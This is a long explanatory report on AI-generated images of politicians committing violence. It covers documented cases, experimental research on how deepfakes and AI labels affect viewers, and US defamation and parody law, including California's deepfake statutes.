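# Satire and incitement in AI-generated images of real politicians committing violence

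## The request and the harms it can cause

Image and video generators are AI models that turn a written description, called a prompt, into a picture or a short clip. Many of them can produce a recognisable living person, and some users ask for a politician who is shooting, stabbing or beating somebody. Some of these users want to mock or smear the politician, some to cheer him on, and some to frighten the people shown as his victims. Violent caricature of the powerful is much older than AI, but generators make it nearly free to produce and can make it look like a photograph. Public argument about these images tends to focus only on whether a given picture is satire or incitement.

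The best-documented dispute of this kind predates AI image generators. On November 7, 2021, Paul Gosar, a Republican congressman from Arizona, posted a doctored clip of Japanese animation in which a character with his face kills Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic congresswoman from New York, and swings two swords at President Joe Biden. Gosar called it a "symbolic cartoon". On November 17 the House voted 223 to 207 to censure him, a formal public rebuke. The resolution, *H. Res. 789* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2021), also removed him from two committees. Michigan Public (2021) reported that only two Republicans voted for it. Gosar had deleted the clip from Twitter before the vote but, according to Rappler, reposted it that evening.

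The debate before the vote is still a good guide to the positions people take (Congressional Record, 2021). Gosar told the House that the cartoon stood for a policy battle over immigration and that he had intended no threat. Andy Biggs, a fellow Arizona Republican who had lived in Japan, argued that the genre's violence is highly stylised and does not aim to move anyone to violence. Ocasio-Cortez objected to the form of the defence, arguing that her colleagues were acting as if nothing they said or did mattered "so long as we claim a lack of meaning". The two sides disagreed about whether the maker's stated intention determines a picture's effect, and neither side's case depended on anyone mistaking the cartoon for a real event.

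In August 2024 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, added an image generator to Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. Journalists at The Verge prompted it with "Barack Obama stabbing Joe Biden with a knife". In *X's new AI image generator will make anything*, Robertson described the resulting image of a smiling Obama holding a knife near the throat of a smiling Biden while stroking his face. xAI had not answered The Verge's question about whether the tool had any rules, and Musk said it let people "have some fun". A reporter for Fortune (2024) found that Grok would depict Obama in a coffin but not Kamala Harris, then the Democratic candidate for president, in handcuffs.

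In the third case, Donald Trump posted the video himself. He shared it on his own network, Truth Social, on October 18, 2025, while nearly seven million people attended "No Kings" rallies against his agenda. Axios' *Trump posts fake video in "KING TRUMP" jet* (2025) describes him wearing a crown, flying a jet and dumping brown sludge on protesters. One of them is a real person, Harry Sisson, a left-wing influencer whose own footage from the New York march was used in the clip, according to Mediaite's *Trump Posts Bizarre AI Video in Which He Airdrops Feces*. Democrats condemned the video, as did Kenny Loggins, whose song plays over it. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, defended it, saying that Trump was using satire to make a point and that "He is not calling for the murder of his political opponents," as quoted in Axios' *Trump's AI memes testing limits between satire and misinformation*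 (2025). Hours later, Jared Moskowitz, a Democratic congressman, posted an AI video of feces landing on Johnson's head and also called it "satire", according to The Independent's *Democrat posts video of poop on Mike Johnson's head*.

### Who does what to whom

A politician in a violent picture may commit the violence, suffer it, or call on others to carry it out. Sometimes the victim is another real politician. Different kinds of depiction expose different people to harm.

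An image of a politician committing violence can damage his reputation, but it can also flatter him. Trump published his own jet video and Gosar's office released the anime clip, so neither man was a victim. Himanta Biswa Sarma, chief minister of the Indian state of Assam, was not a victim either when the state branch of his own party, the Bharatiya Janata Party, posted a video in early 2026 of him shooting at an image of two men in Muslim skull caps. The investigative outlet Bellingcat identified one of the two as Gaurav Gogoi, a leader of the party's main rival in the coming state election. Judging such videos only by whether they are fair to the politician overlooks the people he is shown attacking.

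When a picture shows the politician suffering instead, the politician is the one with something to fear. Examples include an image of Obama in a coffin and the AI video of him being arrested that Trump posted in July 2025, which DW's *Fact check* (2025) judged clearly fake.

A depiction of a politician calling for violence needs a caption or a synthetic voice, and it may show no blood. Milder fakes of this kind are already common. Axios reports that Trump posted a fake video of Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, saying "nobody likes Democrats anymore". If the invented line were an order to attack someone, supporters who believed it might obey and opponents might attack first.

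An image of one real politician attacking another works as both an accusation against the attacker and a threat to the victim. The Grok picture of Obama and Biden can also plausibly be read as a joke. Biden had abandoned his re-election campaign the month before, under pressure from his own party, and a knife is the standard metaphor for betrayal. The eight-word prompt fits that joke and a wish to see Biden dead equally well.

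### From picture to harm

The simplest way a picture can do harm is by being believed. In the Dutch election campaign of October 2025, a Facebook page shared AI images of Frans Timmermans, leader of the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA. Some showed him in handcuffs, and others showed him stealing money from white people's bags to give to refugees. Two sitting members of parliament from the far-right PVV secretly ran the page, according to DutchNews' *GroenLinks-PvdA reports PVV MPs over Timmermans AI threats* (2025), which cites the newspaper that exposed them. Few viewers probably took the theft images for news photographs. The images work more like a claim about his policies presented as a crime, which is part of what makes them hard to classify.

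A picture can also provoke revenge on the person it shows, or on that person's supporters. Death threats against Timmermans appeared in the comments beneath the images, according to DutchReview's *Two right-wing PVV MPs caught creating fake AI images of opposition leader*, and his party went to the police over both the images and the threats. Their placement links the threats fairly closely to the images, although the page's audience presumably already disliked him.

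Events in Indonesia went further, though their cause is harder to isolate. In August 2025 a clip circulated in which the finance minister, Sri Mulyani Indrawati, seemed to call teachers a burden on the state. She denied it and said someone had spliced the clip together from a real speech, according to Tempo's *Sri Mulyani Denies Video Calling Teachers State Burden* (2025). At the end of the month a crowd stormed her house and took furniture and paintings. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Elites vs. Ordinary People* attributes some of the anger behind the protests to the clip. The anger had other causes too, because a police vehicle had killed a motorcycle taxi driver and the minister's real remarks about funding teachers' salaries had drawn a backlash. Asia News Network's *Angry mobs ransack, loot Indonesian officials' homes as unrest escalates* also describes looting at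 other officials' homes. The clip showed no violence, so if it helped bring the crowd to her house, it did so by giving people a grievance they believed.

Some pictures can cause harm even if nobody believes they are real, because they make violence look admirable to people who already support the politician. Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker, made this argument against Gosar when she told the House that putting a death threat into a cartoon made it potentially more dangerous "by normalizing violence". The argument is serious, but the House offered thin evidence for it. The resolution cited the attack on the Capitol of January 6, 2021 as proof that depictions of violence can foment actual violence, but that attack had many causes besides pictures.

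The last way these images cause harm is through fear, which also doesn't require deception. Caitlin Roper, an Australian campaigner against violent video games, received hundreds of harassing posts in 2025, including AI images of her own death. She knew they were fabricated. In some of the videos she wore a blue floral dress that she owns, which someone had evidently copied from an old newspaper photograph. The Star's *AI is making death threats way more realistic* (2025), a reprint from The New York Times, quotes her saying that such details made it "feel more real". Roper is not a politician, but a politician who opens such a file also has to work out how much the sender knows and what he means to do.

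An image on its own rarely shows whether its maker is planning an attack. In May 2025 a man posted the official portrait of Nancy Mace, a Republican congresswoman, with a gun pointed at her face, and prosecutors declined to charge him. In December 2025, according to a press release on Capitol Releases, he and an accomplice allegedly shot a man in Portland, Oregon. The release presents the shooting as proof that the prosecutors were wrong. If the allegation is true, the man was dangerous, but the shooting of someone else does not show that the image announced an attack on Mace.

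### What "satire or incitement" leaves out

Johnson defended the jet video in the usual way, saying that it is satire and does not call for murder. Both claims can be true and Sisson can still have a complaint, because calling something satire and calling it incitement are different kinds of judgement.

Satire criticises a person or institution through ridicule, exaggeration or absurdity. Parody imitates a recognisable person or work for comic or critical effect. The Gosar clip is close to parody in form because it borrows from a well-known series. Whether it is also satire depends on whether it criticises anything.

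Defamation is a false statement of fact that damages a person's reputation. Deception is broader and includes any attempt to make people believe something false, whether or not it damages a reputation. A threat conveys an intention to commit violence against someone. US law punishes only serious threats, which it calls true threats. Incitement is speech that urges others to commit violence or another crime, and countries differ on how imminent and how likely the crime must be before they punish the speech.

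A picture can be both satire and a threat, or it can be defamatory without being satire or incitement. Leiden University's *Spreading fake AI-generated images of Frans Timmermans is slander* (2025) treats the images as defamation in its headline, then quotes the law scholar Bart Schermer, who says freedom of speech ends at threats and incitement.

Which of the words fits often depends on more than the scene itself, including how realistic the image looks. Nobody could mistake Gosar's anime for footage, so it doesn't deceive, though a drawing can still frighten the person it depicts. A photographic style can deceive even when the scene is silly. Landymore made this point in *Elon Musk's New AI Already Being Used to Generate Images* about a Grok picture of Trump and Harris in a cockpit, apparently carrying out the September 11 attacks, which was absurd but lifelike enough to worry about.

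A caption can do more harm than the image itself. A chief minister with a rifle is unremarkable, and Sarma has published a photograph of himself trying one at a sports complex. The party's video added the words "Foreigner-free Assam" and, according to The Wire, "no mercy" and "point blank shot", which made a population the target. American prosecutors relied on a similar combination of image and text in October 2025, when they charged a Minnesota man over a TikTok post about Pam Bondi, the attorney general. SJV Sun's *U.S. charges Minnesota man over TikTok threats against Pam Bondi* describes a target on her forehead, a $45,000 reward and the text "WANTED DEAD OR ALIVE (PREFERABLY DEAD)". Without the text, the post would look much like the Mace image.

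Labels that disclose the use of AI address deception but few other harms. Roper's harassers could have stamped "AI-generated" on every frame without making the images less frightening. Labels can also be lost when content is reposted. In September 2026, a TikTok user posted a video of Vladimir Putin screaming in parliament, with a notice that it contained AI-generated media. In December, an X account reposted it with a Polish caption that treated the outburst as real, and Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) traced it back to the labelled original. Sometimes a claim of satire removes the duty to label. New York requires a disclosure on materially deceptive political media but exempts satire and parody. *The Republican Nominee for New York Governor Made a Creepy, AI-Generated Video* (Cole, 2026) reports that the nominee, Bruce Blakeman, seemed to be relying on that exemption when he called his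 clip of two Democratic opponents satire.

### Who decides, and what they can see

Four parties make decisions about a picture of a politician committing violence, and each has different information. The user knows why he wants the picture and where he plans to put it, but he cannot control what strangers do with it afterwards.

The provider, the company that builds or runs the model, sees the prompt, any photograph the user uploads, and the finished picture. It has to decide within seconds whether to allow the picture, before there is a caption or an audience. If the Assam party office had asked a generator for a chief minister firing at a photograph of two men, the request could have left out the words that caused the outrage.

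The platform that hosts a post can see its caption, account, replies and spread, but usually not the prompt behind the image. Even with this information, platforms have made inconsistent decisions. Twitter left Gosar's clip up, saying the public had an interest in seeing it. X told Roper that several posts depicting her violent death broke no rule, then locked her account for gratuitous gore when she published examples of what she had received. One owner controls both Grok and X, so it could in principle connect a prompt to the resulting post.

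A court can collect nearly all the relevant evidence, including testimony about intent, but it works slowly and only when somebody brings a case. Petitioners took the Assam video to India's Supreme Court, which sent them to the state's High Court on February 16, 2026, according to The Week's *'Why haven't you gone to Gauhati HC?'* (2026). Ten days later the High Court issued a notice to Sarma and set the next hearing for April 21, according to Rediff's *HC notice to Assam CM Himanta over hate speech PILs* (2026). The party had long since deleted the video. Officials disagreed about how to treat it, even though they could see the captions and knew the speaker and the election. In his reply to the court, which Northeast Now summarised, Sarma pointed out that one police station had closed a complaint after finding no offence it could pursue, while another had registered a case and was still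 investigating.

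## What these images do to the people who see them

Supporters and opponents of removing violent AI images of politicians both make claims about how the images affect viewers. Researchers can test such claims by showing a fake to one group and something else to another, then comparing the groups' answers. They have often done this with fake videos of politicians confessing to something or saying something offensive. Nobody seems to have published the same experiment with an AI image of a politician hurting someone, so the evidence on violent images comes from related cases.

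### What circulates

"Deepfake" usually means a synthetic image, recording or video that could pass as an authentic record of a real person or event. Most political fakes are too unrealistic to pass. Wack, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes*, use the word more loosely. They took 70 items about the 2024 US presidential election from a Purdue University database and sorted them by whether each looked realistic and whether it flattered its subject. Unrealistic items made up 78.3 percent of the sample, with 43.5 percent unrealistic and flattering, such as a candidate as a superhero, and 34.8 percent unrealistic and hostile, a type whose makers often call it satire. Only 11.6 percent, about eight items, were both realistic and hostile. Newer AI tools were no more likely than older editing techniques to produce realistic, hostile items.

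The categories don't include violence, and they fit violent images badly. Trump's jet video would count as unrealistic and flattering, although it shows him dumping sludge on a real man. An incident database includes only what somebody noticed and recorded, so the percentages describe 70 known items and may not hold for everything people posted.

*Synthetic politics* measured volume instead. Around the same election, about 12 percent of the images shared on X in its dataset were classified as AI-generated, and around 10 percent of users did 80 percent of the sharing. These figures don't show how many of the images were violent, and they predate the video generators of late 2025 and 2026. Euronews' *Wave of AI videos showing far-right protests in Europe spreads online* (September 2026) described a mass of AI protest videos on TikTok. That isn't a count, but it suggests that the realistic share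 may have grown since 2024.

### Whether people believe them

In an experiment by Barari, Lucas and Munger, fake video deceived people no more often than fake text did, contrary to the usual fear. *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* describes how they worked with industry partners and a professional actor to fake scandals about Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, and presented them to a representative sample of Americans as video, audio or text. The video deceived 42 percent of viewers, the audio 44 percent and the text 42 percent, according to Gaskell, in *Are Deepfakes More Influential Than Other Forms Of Disinformation?* The videos also lowered opinions of Warren, but by about as much as other fake news or an ordinary attack ad, according to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*.

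Results from other experiments differ on the effect of format. In *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, Dan (2025) showed 2,085 people fake evidence of a politician's involvement in a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal. The fake videos substantially damaged the politician's reputation and made participants less likely to say they would vote for him, while text-only fakes did neither. Crudely edited videos were as effective as AI-generated ones.

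In Ireland, Gillian Murphy and colleagues had an undergraduate make the most convincing fakes he could with public tools, then tested them on 443 people. Hedrih (2025) reports in *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* that 6 percent of those who read the invented story as text later said they remembered the event, compared with 14 percent for fake audio or video and 25 percent for a fake made with a paid service. The effect on voting intentions varied with the target. The paid version cut willingness to vote for Simon Harris, the deputy prime minister, by 23 percent and an audio-only version cut it by 31 percent, but fakes of the opposition leader Mary Lou McDonald had no effect. If similar stories can affect politicians this differently, experiments that use only one or two stories will often contradict each other.

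In *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, Ching, Twomey and colleagues (2025) reviewed the 22 relevant studies they found up to April 2024 and judged the evidence inconclusive on whether deepfakes are uniquely persuasive. Many of the experiments did not compare the deepfake with a written version of the same lie.

Evidence about political content from the newest generators is still thin. *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026) matched realistic clips from Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney with human-made footage, and linked overconfidence in telling the two apart to an intention to share. Its 42 videos covered health, the environment and entertainment. In *The Promise of AI-Generated Video Designs for Survey Experiments in International Relations* (2026), researchers expected an AI video to affect people more than written versions of the same scenario, but it fell short of their expectations. This result is closer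 to Barari and colleagues' findings than to Dan's, although the scenario was not a smear of a real politician.

Viewers also mistake real images for fakes. Participants in *Detecting Synthetic, Doubting Authentic* correctly identified 81.8 percent of AI-generated political images but only 64.1 percent of authentic ones. They were especially likely to reject real images that conflicted with their party loyalties. A politician filmed hitting someone can exploit this doubt by calling the footage fake. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) showed people video of a potentially scandalous incident, followed by the politician's response. Viewers judged politicians who falsely called the video a deepfake to be better leaders than those who apologised.

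A fake image can also cast doubt on a real attack. After an assault on Ilhan Omar, a Democratic congresswoman from Minnesota, the former Republican congressional candidate Ted Howze posted a fake photo of her and wrote that the attack was "a staged production". Mother Jones' *AI Fakes Spread Disinformation. Is the Distrust They Create Even Worse?* (2026) reports that most commenters believed the photo was real. Commenters on one partisan page are not a representative sample of the public, but the case shows that a fake picture can lead people to accuse the victim of an attack of staging it.

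Satire can also mislead people even when its author doesn't intend to. In 2019 the communication researchers Garrett, Bond and Poulsen collected false stories that were spreading widely on social media and asked Americans whether they believed them. Mbakwe's *Fact-checking website cracks down on Christian satire site Babylon Bee* reports that many of the stories came from satirical sites and that many people seemed to believe them. The whole set had 120 falsehoods, and one survey sample had 800 people. In Ohio State News' *Too many people think satirical news is real*, the three researchers respond to a columnist who had called one such story "obvious satire". The study doesn't show how often people mistake satire for fact in general, because it included only stories that had already spread, and people may have shared some of them because they were believable. The stories were also text,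 so the result may not carry over to pictures.

### Fakes that nobody believes

A fake can damage a politician's reputation even when viewers doubt it. Michael Hameleers and colleagues showed more than 3,000 people in the United States and the Netherlands either a genuine political speech or a doctored one, then questioned them again over the following week. In the American fake, Nancy Pelosi appeared to sympathise with the Capitol rioters. In the Dutch one, the moderate Christian Democrat Sybrand Buma appeared to give an extreme anti-immigrant speech. Petrova (2026) reports in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* that viewers found the fakes much less believable than the real speeches but still thought worse of the politicians. The politicians' own supporters reacted most strongly. A fact-check further lowered belief in the fakes but did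 not repair the politicians' reputations.

Most of the damage had faded by the end of the week, though a second viewing increased it among the Americans. The team ran the experiment in 2021 with voice actors and slightly flawed video, and better fakes might do more harm or a different kind of harm. *Beyond Credibility* (2025), an experiment with 802 people, similarly found that a deepfake with low credibility still hurt the politician.

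The effect can also be useful. In another experiment, summarised in Harvard Chan School's *Lessons learned*, 1,346 people each watched one of four videos of Trump. Some contained a deepfake of him retracting his false statements about wind energy, either seriously or with satirical humour, and the funny version could reduce belief in the misinformation. A comic fake of a real politician can evidently change opinions, as satirists hope.

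All of these videos show politicians saying things they never said. A lifelike fake of a politician beating somebody would probably hurt his reputation too, since it makes the same kind of accusation as a fake bribe. The result is harder to extend to a cartoon, and harder still to something like the Assam video, which the politician's own party published because it expected supporters to like it.

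### Whether they raise support for violence

Pelosi argued against Gosar that a cartoon killing normalises violence. That is a claim about attitudes, and the nearest classic test of it used words rather than images. Before the 2010 US midterm elections, the political scientist Nathan Kalmoe ran three survey experiments. As he explained in Good Authority, a political science site, participants saw one of two versions of the same political message. One had plain lines such as "I will work hard to get our economy back on track", and the other used mild violent metaphors. The metaphors sharply raised support for violence against political leaders among people with aggressive personalities, especially young adults. Kalmoe concluded that worry about political language was justified, but the people it affected were a minority already prone to aggression.

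Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues (2022), in *Current research overstates American support for political violence*, challenged the surveys this field relies on, which had put support at between 8 and 40 percent of Americans. Their own median estimate was 2.9 percent, compared with 18.5 percent for existing estimates, according to Defusing American Anger's *Many people hugely overstate Americans' support for political violence*. They blamed the survey questions, as UC Santa Barbara's *A Threat Reconsidered* explains. People who didn't follow politics had no way to say "I don't know", so they picked answers arbitrarily, and the scales counted four of the five possible answers as accepting violence. A respondent who answers at random on such a scale usually registers as a supporter. In a published reply, Kalmoe and Mason maintained that violent views depend on partisan context as well as general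 aggressiveness, and accused their critics of downplaying partisanship.

The dispute continues because different questions still produce very different numbers. *Views on democracy and political violence in the United States in 2025* reports that in 2024, 26.2 percent of respondents to a national survey of Americans called violence usually or always justifiable for at least one of 17 political aims. *Uncommon and nonpartisan* asked about particular acts and found 3 percent support for assault and 1.7 percent for murder. *Do Americans Really Support Political Violence?* (2025), from IDEA, a democracy institute at Ohio State University, used an AI interviewer to ask people to explain their answers and found that far fewer endorsed violence than the 24 percent in a recent Politico poll. The lower figures look more trustworthy for predicting attacks, since a person who justifies violence in the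 abstract may be thinking of a revolution against a tyrant.

The objection weakens Kalmoe's experiments less than it weakens the headline percentages. Both of his groups answered the same questions, so careless answers should inflate support equally in each and leave the difference between them unchanged. Careless answering could create a false link between aggression and support for violence, because the same people would score high on both scales at random, but it would not easily explain why the metaphors made a difference. It is still uncertain whether agreeing with a vague statement is any guide to what a person would do.

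Newer work finds small effects. *A populist incitement?* (2026) exposed people in Argentina, Czechia, Germany and Italy to attacks by populist politicians on their opponents. Overall, the attacks had only a marginal effect on support for violence. Uncivil attacks were associated with a marginal rise in support among the populists' followers, mostly for severe acts such as shooting opponents. This finding is the closest to the case of supporters watching a video of their politician with a gun, but the researchers call the results "not excessively strong".

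Real violence that people admire may matter more than AI-generated images of violence. Dolan (2026), in *The “folk hero” narrative surrounding Luigi Mangione increased Democrats’ support for violence*, reports on a study which found that Democrats' support for violence against Republicans rose after Mangione's arrest, which followed the killing of the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, an American health insurer. Supporters had made the suspect a hero, much as a flattering AI video does for a politician, although in this case someone had actually been killed.

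Deception may also lead to violence without violent images. Allegations of election fraud are associated with greater support for political violence among Republicans, but not among Democrats, according to PsyPost's *Election fraud claims heighten support for violence among Republicans but not Democrats*. A fake image of a rival politician stuffing ballot boxes could therefore be more dangerous than a gory cartoon.

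### What labels change

Lawmakers and companies both rely heavily on labels that disclose the use of AI. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested the most favourable version of this remedy, a clear warning before the video starts. In their second experiment, with 275 Americans, a fictional local official seemed to admit on hidden camera to taking a bribe. Of those who saw the deepfake without a warning, 86.5 percent judged him guilty because of it. Of those warned that this particular video was a deepfake, 47.1 percent still did. In a control group, where bar noise drowned out the confession, 10.4 percent judged him guilty.

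Distrust only partly explains why the warning failed. In the first experiment, 52 people saw the warning and agreed that the video was fake, but more than half of them still relied on it to find the official guilty. The groups were small, however, and the official was fictional. Clark and Lewandowsky could not rule out that participants treated the fake confession as part of the researchers' story. People might find it easier to disregard a fake video of a real politician about whom they know other things.

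*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up, reached much the same result in two experiments with 1,250 people each in Britain. In the video, a fake witness accused a fictional politician of a hit-and-run. A deepfake warning reduced judgements of guilt, explaining about 13 percent of the variation in the first experiment and 6 percent in the second. Warned viewers still thought the politician guiltier than people who had never seen the video did. Even a warning combined with a voiceover about the witness's fraud convictions removed only about half of the video's effect.

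Labels on social media posts are usually smaller and easier to miss. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts, half of them real, and asked whether the events had happened. Labels reading "AI-generated" or "Misleading" slightly lowered belief in the labelled AI images, by about 0.27 standard deviations. Two other experiments, in *It Works When It Works*, found that people learned from labels how political images had been made, but the labels changed neither how true people thought the images were nor whether they intended to engage with them. PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages* reports that an AI label did not make written political arguments less persuasive either. That result makes sense, since an argument can be sound whoever wrote it, whereas a photograph is evidence of an event only if the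 event took place.

A "satire" label may work better than an "AI" label because it indicates how to read the content, while an AI label indicates only how it was made. Garrett and colleagues called the satire label "uniquely effective" after finding that people believed labelled stories less, shared them less and trusted the source less. But they tested stories, not pictures, and anyone can label a picture satire.

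In the German experiment, seeing some labelled images also made unlabelled ones seem slightly more authentic, by about a fifth of the labels' direct effect. General warnings have the opposite effect. When Clark and Lewandowsky reminded people that deepfakes exist, viewers of the genuine confession became less sure of the man's guilt, and the two researchers advise against such reminders. None of these label experiments set out to measure anger, so there is almost no evidence that a label will calm an outraged viewer.

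### What a provider can infer

There is good evidence that a fake scandal can damage a politician's reputation and that a warning removes only part of the damage. AI providers therefore have good reason to be careful with photorealistic images of a named politician committing an assault that never happened, since they can't rely on viewers recognizing that the image is fake or on a label to prevent the harm. They also have little reason to treat video as especially dangerous while letting their chatbots write the same false accusation as a news story.

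The experiments give a provider much less reason to refuse drawn or absurd violence. They don't show that such pictures are harmless, because nobody has run the relevant test, and an average effect near zero could hide a strong effect on the few aggressive people Kalmoe identified. A provider can't know whether those people will see the picture. The experiments also question only onlookers, so they don't measure the fear of the person shown as the victim. A provider that refuses a cartoon killing can cite Roper's account of what such images did to her, but it can't cite research showing that the cartoon would make its viewers more violent.

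## When a false picture counts as parody in United States law

In the United States, a politician's main remedy for a fake that damages his reputation is a defamation suit. Suppose somebody uses AI to make a photorealistic picture of a named senator shooting a protester, which never happened, and posts it without a caption. To win, the senator has to prove that the picture conveys a false statement of fact about him, that other people saw it, that it hurts his reputation, and that whoever posted it was at fault. A politician has to prove a very high degree of fault.

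The same law would do little for the protester, if she is a real person, because the picture does not show her doing anything wrong. She would have to argue that it threatens her, and US courts use separate tests for threats and incitement.

### What the senator has to prove

The high standard of fault comes from *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). Four years earlier, the newspaper had printed a full-page advertisement supporting Martin Luther King Jr. that got several details wrong about police action against protesters in Montgomery, Alabama. L. B. Sullivan, the city commissioner who supervised the police, sued although the advertisement did not name him, and an Alabama jury awarded him $500,000. The Supreme Court threw out the award, ruling that a public official who sues over criticism of his official conduct must prove actual malice, which means that the speaker knew the statement was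 false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Whether the speaker acted out of spite is irrelevant. The evidence must also be clear and convincing, a stricter standard than in most civil suits. Later rulings extended the rule to accusations that bear on a politician's fitness for office, as an accusation of shooting a protester does.

The Sullivan rule protects people who make mistakes in good faith. The maker of the senator's picture typed the description himself and knew the shooting never happened. Read literally, the rule would leave him open to liability, along with any caricaturist who draws a politician doing something he never did.

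*Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988) limits when public figures can recover for emotional distress caused by parody. Hustler, a pornographic magazine, had printed a mock Campari advertisement in which Jerry Falwell, a Baptist minister and conservative campaigner, recalled drunken sex with his mother in an outhouse. Small print at the foot of the page told readers not to take it seriously. The jury rejected Falwell's libel claim because no reasonable reader would think the advertisement described real events, but it awarded him $200,000 for emotional distress. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that a public figure cannot recover for emotional distress over such a publication unless it contains a false statement of fact made with actual malice. He cited the long tradition of hostile political cartoons and refused to let juries punish speech for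 being outrageous, because jurors would judge outrageousness by their own tastes. A politician therefore cannot recover for emotional distress over a picture that nobody could take as fact, however cruel it is.

It can be hard to decide whether a picture makes a factual claim. The usual test comes from *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990). An Ohio sports columnist had written that everyone at a wrestling match knew in his heart that the coach, Michael Milkovich, later lied under oath about a brawl there. The newspaper defended the column as opinion. The Supreme Court declined to exempt all opinion from defamation claims, because adding "in my opinion" to an accusation of perjury still leaves an accusation of perjury. Courts ask whether the claim can be proved true or false, and whether a reasonable reader would take it as a claim of fact.

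Whether a senator shot someone can be proved or disproved, and people ordinarily treat a photograph as evidence of an event, so a photorealistic image of the shooting isn't protected on either ground. A "satire" label helps the maker only if it changes how a reasonable viewer understands the picture.

Viewers know that a cartoon of the same scene doesn't record an event, so they take it as a comment, perhaps on the senator's vote for a policing bill, even though anyone can still check whether the senator shot a protester. But a cartoon isn't automatically immune. A caption that gave a date and a street and claimed that police covered up the killing would turn it back into an accusation. A photographic style doesn't automatically rule out parody either, since a lifelike picture of something impossible, such as Trump's jet video, conveys very little as fact.

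Someone may make a realistic picture without meaning to fool anybody, and courts have adapted the actual malice standard to account for this. In *New Times v. Isaacks* (2004), a Texas newspaper had invented a story in which a real judge and a real prosecutor locked up a six-year-old for her book report on *Where the Wild Things Are*. When both officials sued, the Texas Supreme Court asked whether the newspaper knew, or recklessly disregarded, that readers could reasonably take the story as fact. A federal appeals court took a similar approach to a doctored photograph in *Hoffman v. Capital Cities/ABC* (2001). *Los Angeles Magazine* had put the actor Dustin Hoffman's head on the body of a model in an evening gown. Hoffman sued over the use of his likeness, not for defamation, and won $3 million at trial. The appeals court reversed the award because he had not shown that the editors intended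 readers to believe they were seeing his own body.

On this approach, the senator has a good case against someone who asked for "police body camera footage" and posted the result as breaking news, but a weak case against someone who posted the same file in a forum for joke pictures. The thousands of people who then shared it believing it was real might do most of the damage, but he may have no case against them because they neither knew it was false nor seriously doubted it.

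### Whether parody has to announce itself

In 2016 Anthony Novak, of Parma, Ohio, made a Facebook page that copied the name and photograph of his local police department. One of its six posts was a job notice that strongly discouraged minorities from applying. The page lasted about twelve hours. Police arrested Novak, and he spent four days in jail. After a jury acquitted him of using a computer to disrupt police work, he sued.

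The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Novak's region, let much of *Novak v. City of Parma* go ahead in 2019. It wrote that the legal standard is that of a reasonable reader, not the "most gullible person on Facebook". But in 2022 the same court ended the suit because the officers had qualified immunity, which shields officials who did not violate clearly established rights. Novak had deleted comments that called his page fake and had copied the department's warning about the page onto it. The judges thought the officers could reasonably have believed that this went beyond parody, but they did not decide that the page was unlawful.

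When Novak asked the Supreme Court to take the case, the satirical newspaper The Onion filed a brief in his support, written partly as a parody of legal briefs. Its lawyers argued that parody works by imitating something closely enough to fool readers briefly, so that they laugh when they catch on. They said a parody label at the top would spoil this and was unnecessary, because the law already assumes a reasonable reader who can notice absurdity. The Court declined to hear the case in February 2023, so the brief has no legal force, though it has been influential.

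The argument works better for prose than for a photorealistic picture. A reader who believes the headline of a mock news story can still see the joke in the paragraphs that follow, but a still picture of a senator with a gun has no such text, and the scene isn't absurd in itself. The look of a drawing, the name of the publication, or crude editing also used to help readers recognize parody. Better generators remove the crude editing, and reposting removes the name. The mock campaign advertisement for Kamala Harris that started the litigation in California had the word "parody" in its title when its maker posted it, but Elon Musk reposted it to his followers without the word.

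Defenders of unlabelled parody can reply that the reasonable-viewer standard may change. Someone who knows that anybody can make a realistic picture in seconds has less reason to treat an anonymous one as evidence. Viewers already mistake many authentic political images for fakes. If that habit spreads, courts may find fewer fakes defamatory, but this would be because photographs had lost much of their value as proof.

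### California's two laws

Lawmakers in several states decided that defamation suits were too slow for elections and passed laws aimed at deepfakes. The California dispute began on July 26, 2024, when Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name Mr Reagan, posted the mock Harris advertisement. In it, an AI imitation of her voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Governor Gavin Newsom denounced the video and on September 17 signed two bills, AB 2839 and AB 2655. Kohls sued within minutes, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a page kept by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents him.

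AB 2839 applied to people who make and share deepfakes. It covered the 120 days before an election, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024). In that period it banned realistic fakes that showed a candidate or elected official doing or saying something he hadn't, if they were reasonably likely to harm his reputation or his chances of election. The senator's picture would have fitted this description. Makers of satire and parody could avoid the ban only by labeling their work as manipulated for that purpose, in type so large it would often fill the screen. Anyone who received a banned item could sue.

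Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California provisionally blocked the law on October 2, 2024, in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), and struck it down on August 29, 2025, in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025). Because the law singled out speech by its content, it had to pass strict scrutiny, which requires a state to show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it. Mendez accepted that protecting elections from deepfakes is a compelling interest. But he found that the law reached far beyond defamation, since it required only likely harm and let people who had suffered no harm sue. He thought that existing defamation and privacy law, fact-checking and public education would restrict less speech.

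Mendez also objected that the law punished fakes that hurt a candidate and left flattering ones alone. An opponent who posted the picture of the shooting senator to discredit him would break the law, while a supporter who posted the same picture to celebrate him might not. Mendez also found the standard too vague because the same fake can please some voters and repel others, as with an AI video of a candidate calling for open borders. When he asked the state's lawyer whether the Harris video broke the law, the lawyer took no position.

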